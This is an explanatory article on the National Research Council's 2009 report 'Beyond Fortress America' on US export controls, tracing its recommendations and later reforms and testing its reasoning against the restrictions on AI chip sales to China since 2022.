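# "Beyond Fortress America" (2009) and the case against restrictive controls on AI technology

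## Why did the report say that security controls were harming American security?

The National Research Council's *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) examines the rules the United States uses to restrict the movement of technology, technical information and foreign scientists in the name of national security. The council is the working arm of the National Academies, the private bodies that advise the US government on science. The report's twenty-member committee was chaired by John Hennessy, a computer architect and then president of Stanford University, and Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general who had been national security adviser to Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush. The committee was asked to describe how science, the world economy and geopolitics had changed since the government built its controls, identify what was wrong with those controls, and recommend fundamental changes.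 It released the report on 8 January 2009, twelve days before Barack Obama took office, and wanted him to act that month, according to the Stanford news story *Hennessy urges Obama to overhaul export controls*.

Exporters had complained for decades that controls cost them sales. The committee argued that the controls were also weakening the armed forces and intelligence services they were meant to protect.

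### The controls

An export control forbids sending a listed item or piece of information abroad without a government licence. Weapons are a simple case, but dual-use technology, such as computer processors and encryption chips, is harder because it has both commercial and military uses. In 2009 the United States ran two main control lists. The State Department kept the Munitions List, for arms, under strict rules called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department kept the Commerce Control List, for dual-use items, which had almost 3,000 entries. Congress had last written a dual-use export law in 1979. That law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers.

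Since 1994 the rules had also applied inside the country. The law treats releasing controlled technical information to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export", because that person may later take the knowledge home. Explaining a controlled instrument to a foreign doctoral student in California could therefore require a licence, much as shipping the instrument abroad would.

During the Cold War the allies applied such controls together. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in which each member could review and veto another member's sales to the Soviet bloc. The members disbanded it after the Soviet Union fell. Its successor for conventional arms and dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1995, had 40 members by 2009, but none of them could veto another's sales. Each government followed the common guidelines at its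 own discretion, and the members disagreed about which countries were dangerous, especially about China. In 2003 the European Union agreed to let China invest 230 million euros in its satellite navigation system, despite American protests about the transfer of dual-use technology. The United States suspected its partners of taking security too lightly, and several of them suspected it of using security as cover for commercial advantage.

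### One technology base

During the Cold War, the United States funded research so that its forces could field better weapons than the numerically larger Soviet forces, and it kept the results from the Soviets. The National Academies committee called the first part the "run faster" strategy. The findings in its report, *Beyond “Fortress America”*, amount to an argument that restricting access to research had begun to slow the research itself.

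In the 1970s the American military bought much of its technology from separate and often secret suppliers. Commercial markets then outgrew the military market and drew investment, and by 2000 military and commercial customers were using the same components in all but a few niches. In the Iraq war of 2003, commercial services carried 80 percent of satellite communications. A rule that shrinks an American electronics firm's market now also shrinks one of the Pentagon's suppliers. Some firms with useful inventions refused military work because they believed (often wrongly, the committee noted) that this would let them avoid controls.

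The committee also collected cases where export rules directly hindered military operations. Countries that had bought the American F-16 fighter could transfer only non-major spare parts to one another, and emergency repairs by one country for another required an official transfer licence, even in a theatre of war. The Atlas V rocket, which launched American national security satellites, used a Russian engine, and export rules kept American engineers from working on faults with the engine's Russian designers.

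Meanwhile, other countries had built strong science of their own. Between 1997 and 2006, the American share of articles in the journals of the American Physical Society fell from 50 to 30 percent. The falling share shows that other countries were producing more, not that American physics had got worse. Japan led in flat screens and South Korea in memory chips, and an export control works only if the buyer cannot get the technology from another country.

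Suppose the United States alone forbids the sale of a component that a German firm also makes. The buyer gets it from the German firm, which gains revenue that the American firm could have spent on its next product. American intelligence also understands the buyer's equipment less well than it would if the parts were American. If no foreign firm makes the component yet, the ban gives one a reason to start. The committee thought that the control lists gave rivals a "road-map" to the products worth funding.

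The report applied the same reasoning to people. The president of Bell Labs, the telephone research laboratory by then part of Alcatel-Lucent, told the committee that Chinese researchers at the company's Shanghai venture could work on fourth-generation wireless systems with colleagues in Germany, while export controls kept the New Jersey laboratory out of the work. Visa law also kept out talented people. Most foreign students had to convince a consular officer that they would return home with what they had learned, so officers had to reject those who admitted hoping for an American career.

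All of this depends on foreign availability, meaning that a buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere in quantities that make the American control ineffective. In that case, the control does harm without denying the buyer anything. Without foreign availability, the control does deny the buyer something, at least for a while, and this has to be weighed against the harm.

### A technological Maginot Line

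The committee called the export control lists a technological Maginot Line, after the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s, which the German army went around in 1940. It granted that the lists had largely worked against the Soviet Union when they were shorter and officials could tie each entry to a known Soviet military need. After that, officials kept adding items and rarely removed any, because adding an item was safe and easy, while removing one meant a dispute between departments.

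The committee described seven defects in the control lists. A list cannot keep up with what is for sale around the world, and the officials who maintain it cannot also be working researchers in every field it covers. Many technologies range from harmless to sensitive grades, and the boundary between the two shifts faster than officials update the list. Lists also suit tangible things, such as nuclear weapons, much better than they suit knowledge. The State and Commerce lists overlapped, so exporters had to work out which department ruled on their product. Some good scientists avoided listed fields because they feared that they could not publish or could not hire the students they wanted. The lists could also protect foreign industries, because once a country got an item onto an international list, American authorities would stop American firms from selling it in that country. The committee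 still conceded that lists were "the only way" to keep track of items, and its remedies aimed to prune them.

The report gives computers as one example. The Commerce Control List covered computers rated above 0.75 "weighted" teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations a second). Yet anyone could follow instructions from the internet to link eight Cell processors, the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 games console, and reach 1 teraflop, which appears to be a third above the limit.

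The two figures are in different units. The Commerce formula counts 64-bit arithmetic and multiplies the raw speed by 0.9 for vector processors, a type once common in supercomputers, and by 0.3 for everything else. If each chip supplies an eighth of a teraflop, eight chips come to either 0.9 or 0.3 weighted teraflops, and the lower figure is well short of the threshold. At the 0.3 weight, a builder needs 2.5 raw teraflops, or twenty chips. Twenty consoles were not hard to buy either, so the point about availability is probably still right, but the printed comparison does not establish it. The example beside it does not have this problem. The list covered encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, although anyone could download stronger methods such as Twofish and Serpent.

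### The satellite case

Satellites were the stock example in the wider debate, though the committee gave them only a few lines in its footnotes. Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce list to the Munitions List in 1999. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, announced in 2002 that it would build "ITAR-free" satellites, with no parts that fell under the American arms rules, and launched the first in 2005. Other European firms followed. A European programme begun in 2004 set out to replace 18 key space components under American restrictions, and a second phase added 54 more. The committee saw this as a case of American controls serving as a road map for foreign competitors.

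The footnotes do not explain why Congress acted. Burris (2010) recounted in *Tilting at windmills*, a McGill University law thesis, that after Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed in the mid-1990s, two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, shared technical information with the Chinese side without the proper licences. Information that makes a space launcher more reliable can do the same for a ballistic missile.

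American manufacturers almost certainly then lost market share. Their share of world satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, according to a 2007 survey by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) restated. The survey estimated that the ITAR process lost them $588 million a year in foreign sales. The industry's own estimate was much larger. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*, the Aerospace Industries Association blamed the 1999 change for $20.8 billion in losses to satellite makers between 1999 and 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year.

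People were arguing about how much of this the controls had caused well before 2009. In 2001, the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the State Department also blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites. In *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed to governments in Europe, Japan, China and India that had decided to build up their own satellite industries. Even The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay that blamed the rules for $2.5 billion to $6 billion in lost business, called them "just one factor" in the downturn.

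The most damaging reply came later, in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020), which extended the figures beyond the years covered by the earlier studies. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its old level, and in 2013, with satellites still on the Munitions List, it reached 69 percent, higher than before the change. The 1996–98 baseline was also poor, because manufacturers book revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites counted had been ordered during an earlier period of ITAR control. Then the dot-com crash hit the telecommunications firms that buy satellites. The best-selling "ITAR-free" model turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers had never applied for licences, and by 2013 its maker had dropped the line.

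The recovery shows that American satellite makers could survive the Munitions List, but, as Hoffner allowed, their market share might have been even higher without it. Market share can also swing sharply because customers order so few satellites, just 21 a year by one count that Burris quoted. Individual contracts are better evidence. The Space Review named Arabsat and Telesat Canada as buyers that went to a European builder because of American licensing, and found that after 1999 no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules. The loss of Chinese customers was close to what Congress intended, but the loss of the Canadian one fits the committee's complaint much better, because that buyer came from a friendly country. None of these studies separates the effect of the 1999 change from that of the crash or of European industrial policy.

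### How good was the evidence?

The committee worked from earlier reports, expert testimony and its own debates. The National Research Council set it up after a parent committee had already agreed that the system's problems were large and pervasive, so it did not start from a neutral position. According to the National Academies' *The Committee on Science, Security, and Prosperity Biographies*, its members included the presidents of Stanford and Purdue, a founder of Sun Microsystems and an Eli Lilly vice president, all from institutions that stood to gain from lighter rules. But it is hard to dismiss the committee as a lobby for exporters, because it also included Bobby Ray Inman, who had directed the National Security Agency; Ruth David, who had run science and technology at the CIA; and Mitchel Wallerstein, who had handled trade security policy at the Pentagon.

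The report's numerical evidence was weak. The committee reported from the 2007 survey that compliance costs "average $50 million annually" across 202 aerospace companies. Burris traced the figure and gave it as the cost to the whole industry, about $250,000 per respondent, though a reader could easily take the report's wording to mean the cost to each firm. He also found no sign that the surveyors had chosen firms at random. Evidence elsewhere in the field was also weak. The Space Foundation's 2008 *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* acknowledged that much of the past evidence was anecdotal. A 1987 Academies study had warned that reliable data on the effects of controls were very hard to get, and Burris noticed that the 2009 report carried no such warning.

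Burris pointed out, as a further objection, that the State Department refused only about one percent of licence applications in 2006, and that by 2008 it was deciding them in 16 days on average, compared with 27 at the supposedly friendlier Commerce Department. These figures weaken the committee's case less than they seem to. As Burris himself acknowledged, a refusal rate leaves out the firms that never apply and the foreign customers who never ask, and the committee was most worried about them.

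A larger gap is that the findings describe at length the harm controls did but don't estimate what they had kept out of hostile hands. Burris thought it obvious that Iran and North Korea would have got further in space, or got there sooner, without the controls, though he had no measurement either. *Export Controls Now Threaten National Security, Panel Says*, a notice by the Federation of American Scientists, found the committee's case "compelling" when the report appeared. The case is compelling as an account of how controls can backfire, but it doesn't show how often they do.

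### What the committee would still control

The committee wanted to keep some export controls. It favoured strong restrictions on technology critical to the spread of nuclear weapons, on physical access to certain pathogens, and on breakthroughs with uniquely military uses, such as stealth. For everything else, it put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a restriction, and its recommendations set out four conditions based on that principle.

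The report also accepted some unilateral controls on dual-use technology. The committee wrote that these could work for the few items for which the United States was the sole supplier or had "overwhelming market dominance", and perhaps, for a limited period, in the few fields where American companies and laboratories had a commanding lead. This exception matters much more for today's controls on advanced AI chips than it seemed to in 2009.

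In the introduction to *Beyond “Fortress America”*, the National Research Council committee recognised concerns that China might become a serious military and economic challenge, and that Russia, which had invaded Georgia a few months earlier, might become a military threat again. It wrote that even then its findings and recommendations "would be the same". In a footnote, it added that if Russia used force against Ukraine or the Baltic states, the United States would have to reassess all its policy towards Russia, but that this would still not justify export controls unsuited to a world in which technology had spread so widely.

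"Beyond Fortress America" reasoned that even a serious threat from a rival could not restore the technological dominance that the United States had during the Cold War. This is sound for goods that a rival can buy elsewhere, because controls on them are useless however dangerous a country such as China becomes. But the reasoning fails for goods that the rival cannot buy elsewhere, because a greater threat makes it more valuable to deny them, and the committee had already agreed that denial could sometimes work.

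## What did it recommend, and what became of the recommendations?

The National Academies committee recommended rebuilding the licensing process, exempting open research and goods already on sale abroad, and making it easier for foreign scientists to come and stay. It wanted the new president to act without waiting for Congress, so it designed these proposals to fit into one executive order under his existing emergency powers. Congress could watch the results and later keep what worked.

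### A reason for every restriction

The new licensing process would start from a presumption of openness. Officials would have to make the case for a control, and they would have to give American scientific and technological competitiveness the same weight as military capability. They could restrict an unclassified technology only if all four of these conditions held:

1. The United States, alone or with cooperating allies, has a technology that gives an identifiable military advantage, and the advantage is likely to last for a significant period, meaning the time needed to field a system based on that technology.
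2. The United States, alone or with allies, controls the technology well enough to keep it from possible adversaries.
3. The restriction does not impose costs and inefficiencies out of proportion to its security benefits.
4. Officials re-examine and re-justify the restriction periodically.

The demand for a lasting advantage is stricter than it looks. A two-year lead in a sensor does not qualify if the weapon that uses it takes ten years to field. A technology that armed forces can put to use within months passes much more easily. The demand for proportionate cost is looser, because the committee offered no way to measure costs or benefits, so the result would have depended heavily on who weighed them.

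To make officials carry out the reviews, the committee proposed a "sunset" rule. Every twelve months, each item would drop off the control lists unless officials found that removing it would pose a substantial risk to national security. Classified weapons systems would stay on the lists, as would anything for which the Pentagon made a compelling case. If a technology came in several grades, any grade sold openly abroad would come off the lists.

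The committee's formal recommendation applies this rule only to items that the United States controls unilaterally, but the accompanying explanation applies it to "every item on every list". The difference is large because most entries on the Commerce Control List follow multilateral agreements. The committee suggested starting with the 128 Commerce categories that no multilateral regime covered. Scowcroft favoured a broad reading. In written answers printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009), the record of a hearing that February, he said that the rule was meant for the Munitions List too.

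### One licence dispute, step by step

"Beyond Fortress America" recommended creating a Coordinating Center for Export Controls, a small office within the National Security Council structure whose director would report to the national security adviser. In 2009 a firm that wanted to sell an infrared sensor to a buyer in Brazil had to work out for itself whether to apply to the Commerce Department or the State Department. Scowcroft told the House Committee on Science and Technology that a wrong guess meant months of delay. Under the proposal, the firm would apply to the center, and the director would choose the department in a decision that bound both.

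If the director sends the case to Commerce, the centre gives Commerce a deadline and posts the application on a public website so that researchers, companies and other departments can comment. The director may also rule that the firm automatically gets its licence, on the terms it asked for, if Commerce misses the deadline.

Commerce consults the other departments, as it already did, and refuses. The firm then appeals to a panel of seven active or retired federal judges, three of whom take the case. The firm shows that the French sensor is on sale, and the Pentagon argues that it is not as good. The judges must hear the case within 60 days and rule within another 30. If the firm wins, the losing side has 15 days to appeal to the president, and only over extraordinary issues of national security or economic competitiveness. Without such an appeal, the ruling serves as the licence, at most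 105 days after the firm appealed. Delay by a department could help the exporter, but if the judges miss their deadline, the refusal stands.

The committee chose judges because they are used to secret evidence and conflicting expert testimony and have no stake in the result, and because no standing body of experts could cover every field. It rejected an interagency group as likely to become "just another debating society".

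Something like that group already existed for dual-use licences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a dispute between departments goes first to a committee of officials, then to assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. The steps before the president are allowed 90 days in total. At each level, the departments that disagree make the decision. An outside panel would have broken such deadlocks, but its judges would also have ruled on whether a particular buyer was likely to divert a product to a forbidden use, which is partly a question of intelligence and policy. Scowcroft assured the House that the reforms would not "challenge agency expertise", but that is hard to believe of a panel that could overturn an agency's refusal.

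### Two exemptions

The second recommendation would have exempted whole classes of material from the system. One exemption already existed under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. The directive protects "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. It does not cover proprietary research or industrial development. If the government wants to keep fundamental research secret, it has to classify it. The National Academies committee asked the president to reaffirm the directive as it stood and opposed any ban on publishing work that officials had not classified from the outset.

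The directive's weakness was how agencies applied it. Claude Canizares, an MIT physicist who had served on the report's committee, told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the arms rules covered even the position of the screw holes used to attach a scientific instrument to a satellite. The graduate student who would normally drill the holes could not have that information. He expected change to be slow because it depended on the habits of contracting officers in many agencies.

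The "economic competitiveness exemption" was new. It would have freed dual-use items from control wherever they, or something that did the same job, were available without restriction in open markets abroad. Officials could still control an item on any of four grounds:

- They have classified it for national security reasons.
- It comes from a federal grant or contract whose recipient accepted written export restrictions at the start.
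- A recognised professional body has recommended standards for controlling it.
- It is unpublished information, or a product that is not readily available on the open market outside the United States.

For items that foreign firms did not sell yet but soon would, officials would weigh the benefit of briefly delaying a rival against the benefit of letting an American company take the market first, which might be worth more.

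The exemption also had a large gap, because the State Department could still declare hostile countries, terrorist organisations or individuals ineligible for American exports. The committee accepted that these foreign policy controls did not require a demonstrable threat. A president could therefore probably have cut off exports to China without breaching the exemption.

### Visas

The third recommendation was to ease visa rules for foreign scientists and students. A scientist or graduate student backed by a qualified university, scientific body or company would get a visa decision within 30 days. Foreign students who earned an advanced degree in science, engineering or another field of national need would automatically get an extra year to look for work or further study. Those who found a job and passed security screening would receive a work permit and a faster route to residence, and the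 others' visas would expire. American scientists could vouch for applicants in their own field, to help consular officers judge whether an applicant posed a real security threat. Scientific skill would also raise an applicant's priority for a visa and citizenship.

The 30-day limit was a modest recommendation, since it was already common practice, according to a footnote in the report. Scowcroft told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the system worked for 95 percent of applications, but that scientists were concentrated in the difficult five percent. When asked how agencies should speed up those cases, he said the report did not specify.

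### The hearing of February 2009

Bart Gordon, the House committee's Democratic chairman, had welcomed the report in January as "a serious attempt to better understand the nature of the problem", according to the American Institute of Physics's *Reform Export and Visa Controls, Says Report* (2009). All four witnesses at his hearing on 25 February wanted looser controls, and two of them, Scowcroft and Canizares, had helped to write the report. The senior Republican, Ralph Hall, agreed that the current system worked against the national interest. The hearing lasted less than an hour because members had to vote.

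Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican with many aerospace workers in his district, objected. He accepted that the arms rules needed reform, but argued that American technology had improved Chinese missiles in the 1990s and that advocates of reform avoided talking about China. He asked the witnesses whether they would accept tougher controls on China and other potential enemies than on democracies. Canizares said yes, and added that the report's recommendations allowed for it. Thomas Young, a retired Lockheed Martin executive, also agreed, with reservations. Scowcroft would not say yes or no. He said that if the Chinese could buy the same product from the British or the French, controlling it would not solve Rohrabacher's problem and would hurt American competitiveness.

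Rohrabacher compared the trade to French help for Hitler but did not ask about products that nobody else would sell, and the chairman then moved on.

After the hearing, the committee sent harder questions in writing, including one on how the report's approach would stop China from exploiting American technology. Scowcroft answered that the report did not deal specifically with China's efforts, and he said that multilateral regimes such as the Wassenaar Arrangement needed to be redesigned. But staff had noted in their briefing for the hearing that the report made no recommendations on those regimes. Scowcroft also wrote that buyers in third countries could resell American goods to China without any international legal restraint. American regulations do require licences for many such re-exports, though a foreign reseller might ignore them.

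Gabrielle Giffords, an Arizona Democrat, objected that the visa proposals gave preference to people with advanced degrees "with no discussion at all of security concerns". Scowcroft called this a mischaracterisation. He wrote that vouching would add to the screening and that graduates could take jobs only after passing it.

### The Obama reform

Obama did not issue the order the committee had wanted in January. He announced a review of export controls in August 2009, and in April 2010 his defence secretary, Robert Gates, proposed a system with one control list, one licensing agency, one body to coordinate enforcement and one computer system. There is little evidence that the report prompted the review or the proposal. Obama had promised a review of the arms rules during his campaign, government auditors had put the whole system on their high-risk list in 2007, and many trade associations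 and think tanks were asking for change.

Some in Congress resisted, including Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She said in 2011 that "a compelling case has not been made for the wholesale restructuring" of the system, and that the reforms were straining its staff to breaking point. In *The U.S. Export Control System and the President's Reform Initiative*, Fergusson and Kerr (2012) described two bills then before Congress, hers to renew the 1979 law and a Democratic one to replace it. Neither bill passed.

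The administration never merged the two lists, but it did go through the Munitions List category by category and move less sensitive items, mostly parts and components, to the Commerce list. Most of these still needed a licence for every country but Canada, but a new exception let many of them go to 36 close partners without one. The reform's most solid result was a drop in licence applications. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent between 2010 and 2018, while Commerce's rose by 55 percent. The combined total fell by almost a third, from 104,133 applications to 71,294.

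The other three goals fared worse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. Creating a single licensing agency required legislation, and the administration never made a specific proposal for one. An Export Enforcement Coordination Center opened in 2012, but it coordinated the existing enforcement agencies without merging them. In 2019, auditors found that its procedures for working with the intelligence agencies were still unfinished. Commerce, State and Defense began to use one database for reviewing applications, but exporters were to keep filing through separate portals.

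Satellites did move from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. A government review concluded in 2012 that most commercial communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without unacceptable risk. Congress repealed its 1999 rule in the defence act for 2013, and the administration completed the move in January 2017. The defence act also barred satellite exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, and launches there, unless the president granted a waiver. This was close to the two tracks that Rohrabacher had asked for.

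The government never created most of the bodies the 2009 committee proposed, including the coordinating centre and the panel of judges, and disputes over dual-use licences still go through the interagency committees. The four conditions survived only in part. In 2011 Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official in charge of export rules, listed seven principles for the reform. These included focusing controls on a small core of key items and letting officials update the control lists as technology spread. He did not include a test of whether a control's costs were proportionate, and he allowed unilateral controls that served an existing legal or foreign policy objective.

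The closest thing to the sunset rule is a class of controls called 0Y521, created in 2012 for items, typically emerging technologies, that no list yet covers. Such a control lapses after a year unless officials give the item a regular entry or extend the control. They may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked its partners in a multilateral regime to adopt the same control. Any further extension requires a senior Commerce official to find that it is in the national interest. Officials must therefore justify keeping controls on new items, as the committee wanted, but older entries stay until somebody removes them.

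The government did not adopt the economic competitiveness exemption either. Foreign availability remained a factor for officials to consider, as it had been since 1969, and exporters could sometimes use it to reverse a refusal. The research exemption, which was already policy, survived. The visa proposals fell outside the export reform. A 2016 Homeland Security rule let foreign science and engineering graduates work for up to 36 months after their degrees, up from 29, but the extra time was only for graduates who had an employer, whereas the committee had proposed a year to look for a job.

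### The 2018 Act and after

Congress finally passed a dual-use statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018. The act has no expiry date, so presidents no longer need emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. It changed little about existing controls. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that the act codified long-standing Commerce policies and did not require changes to the regulations.

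The Act's new provisions mostly ran against the spirit of the 2009 report. They required the government to set up a regular process, led by Commerce, for identifying and controlling "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security, and Commerce soon consulted on whether artificial intelligence belonged among them. The Act also ordered a review of licence requirements for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Officials had to assess how a proposed export would affect the American defence industrial base, whereas the 2009 committee had worried that refusing exports would damage that base. The Trump administration then used the controls mainly against China, most prominently against the telecommunications company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service.

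The National Academies returned to the subject in 2022 with *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage*. Like the 2009 report, it treats an open research system as the basis of American technological leadership and questions controls built on lists. The 2009 committee had wanted a better test for each item on the list, but the 2022 report questions whether officials can protect the country's lead by picking out narrow technologies at all, because most modern applications run on integrated platforms shared worldwide.

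Critics of controls on AI chips, models and foreign researchers often argue, as "Beyond Fortress America" did in 2009, that restrictions build up foreign competitors and drive away talent. But no AI-policy text is known to cite the report, and the critics may well have reached these arguments independently.

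## Does the argument hold for AI chips sold to China?

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. These chips are the hardest case for the argument of "Beyond Fortress America" because China has no other source of chips this good. The committee reasoned mainly about goods that a refused buyer could get elsewhere, such as games-console processors and European satellites.

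### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote the first rule with the aim of slowing China's military modernisation and surveillance. It covered AI chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. Officials then learned that chips just below the limits could train AI models nearly as well, so the bureau tightened the limits in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

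Policy on Nvidia's weaker chips for China changed several times. The administration blocked the H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July, and in December also approved the much stronger H200, according to *AI and the American Dream* (2026), testimony to the Senate Banking Committee by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. President Trump wanted 25 percent of the H200 proceeds for the government, ABC News reported in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

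The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. An exporter could send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The same day, Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on such chips when they pass through the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. By April, Feith said, China had received no H200s, perhaps because Beijing was discouraging purchases. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

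The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that never enter China. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

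Congress may go further. In June, Feith urged senators to pass bills including the AI Overwatch Act, which would write limits on chip sales into law, and the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to build in measures against smuggling.

### How Nvidia fitted a chip under the limit

The 2023 rule gives each chip a score called total processing performance. To calculate it, take the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

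989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main limit is 4,800, so the H100 is more than three times over it.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections to make the A800 and H800 for China, both listed in arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (2023). The 2023 rule dropped the connection test, which brought the H800 under control. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have wired together many small chips that each stayed under 4,800, a workaround like the one in the 2009 committee's PlayStation example.

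The rule also covers a lower band of data-centre chips, which exporters may sell to China only after notifying the bureau. A chip falls into this band if it scores at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)*:

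148 × 16 = 2,368

That is 32 points below the first threshold. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, also below the second threshold. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

The episode supports the committee's complaint that sellers can move faster than the officials who keep a list. But the H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's score, so the limit did deny Chinese buyers a great deal of processing power. The score didn't measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one. Feith said the H20's enhanced bandwidth made it useful for running AI on a large scale. The January 2026 rule limits both the score and memory bandwidth, but loosely. It allows a score of up to 21,000 and permits the H200, which has the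 same processor as the H100 and nearly seven times the H20's score.

### Is there a lasting military advantage?

For chips, the military advantage that the committee required is indirect. The bureau argued in 2023 that advanced chips train AI models, which can then help with weapons design, target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. The bureau conceded that some do, but said advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons.

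Nvidia has a wide technical lead over Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lagged Nvidia's H100, from 2022. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected Huawei to have no chip matching Nvidia's H200, from 2024, until at least the last quarter of 2027.

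The committee wanted a lead to be measured against the time needed to field a system. By that standard, three or four years is too short for most new missiles but long enough for software. Feith pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of what AI could do in cyber attacks. So the condition probably holds for cyber operations and intelligence analysis, but the case is weaker for new weapons. All of these figures measure computing power, though, and nobody has shown how much military strength a given amount of computing power provides.

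### Can the United States keep the chips out?

The committee made its exception for sole suppliers because a buyer they refuse cannot buy elsewhere. The United States and its allies together come close to being the sole supplier of AI chips. Nvidia depends on TSMC, and the most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Netherlands, which American and Dutch officials have kept out of China since 2019. The bureau said it had aimed the 2022 rule at "key gateway items" that China did not make. China still makes few of them. Feith cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

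Smuggling is the main weakness of the controls. Feith, who defends them, cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's total AI computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to move $2.5 billion of servers to China through Malaysia. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's claim, based on its own data, that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power reached China.

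Other chips reached Chinese companies through gaps in the rules. Feith argued that when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it accidentally let Chinese firms' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore buy Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) maintained in guidance on 31 May that these sales had always needed a licence, because the requirement was older than the abandoned rule. Chinese firms could also rent chips abroad. The November rule restricts such rentals once a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with a combined score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent smaller blocks from several unconnected operators.

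The leaks supplied a large part of what China had, but they are small next to American production. Production in 2026 alone would be about ten times the middle smuggling estimate in number of chips, and those chips are more powerful. Although the controls have plainly not kept the technology from China, they have limited how much of it China gets. The amount matters for AI because developers need huge numbers of chips to train and run the largest models.

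Washington could also give up much of the lead by choice. IFP calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 6.7 times and near parity. The January rule's cap on volume rules out the worst of those cases, but it still allows sales of a chip that China cannot make.

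### Are the costs proportionate?

Critics of the chip controls use the same "run faster" reasoning as the 2009 committee. One commenter told the bureau that American companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals. Castellano (2026) argued in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls may be helping Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, in a way that subsidies never could. The newest rule has costs as well. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

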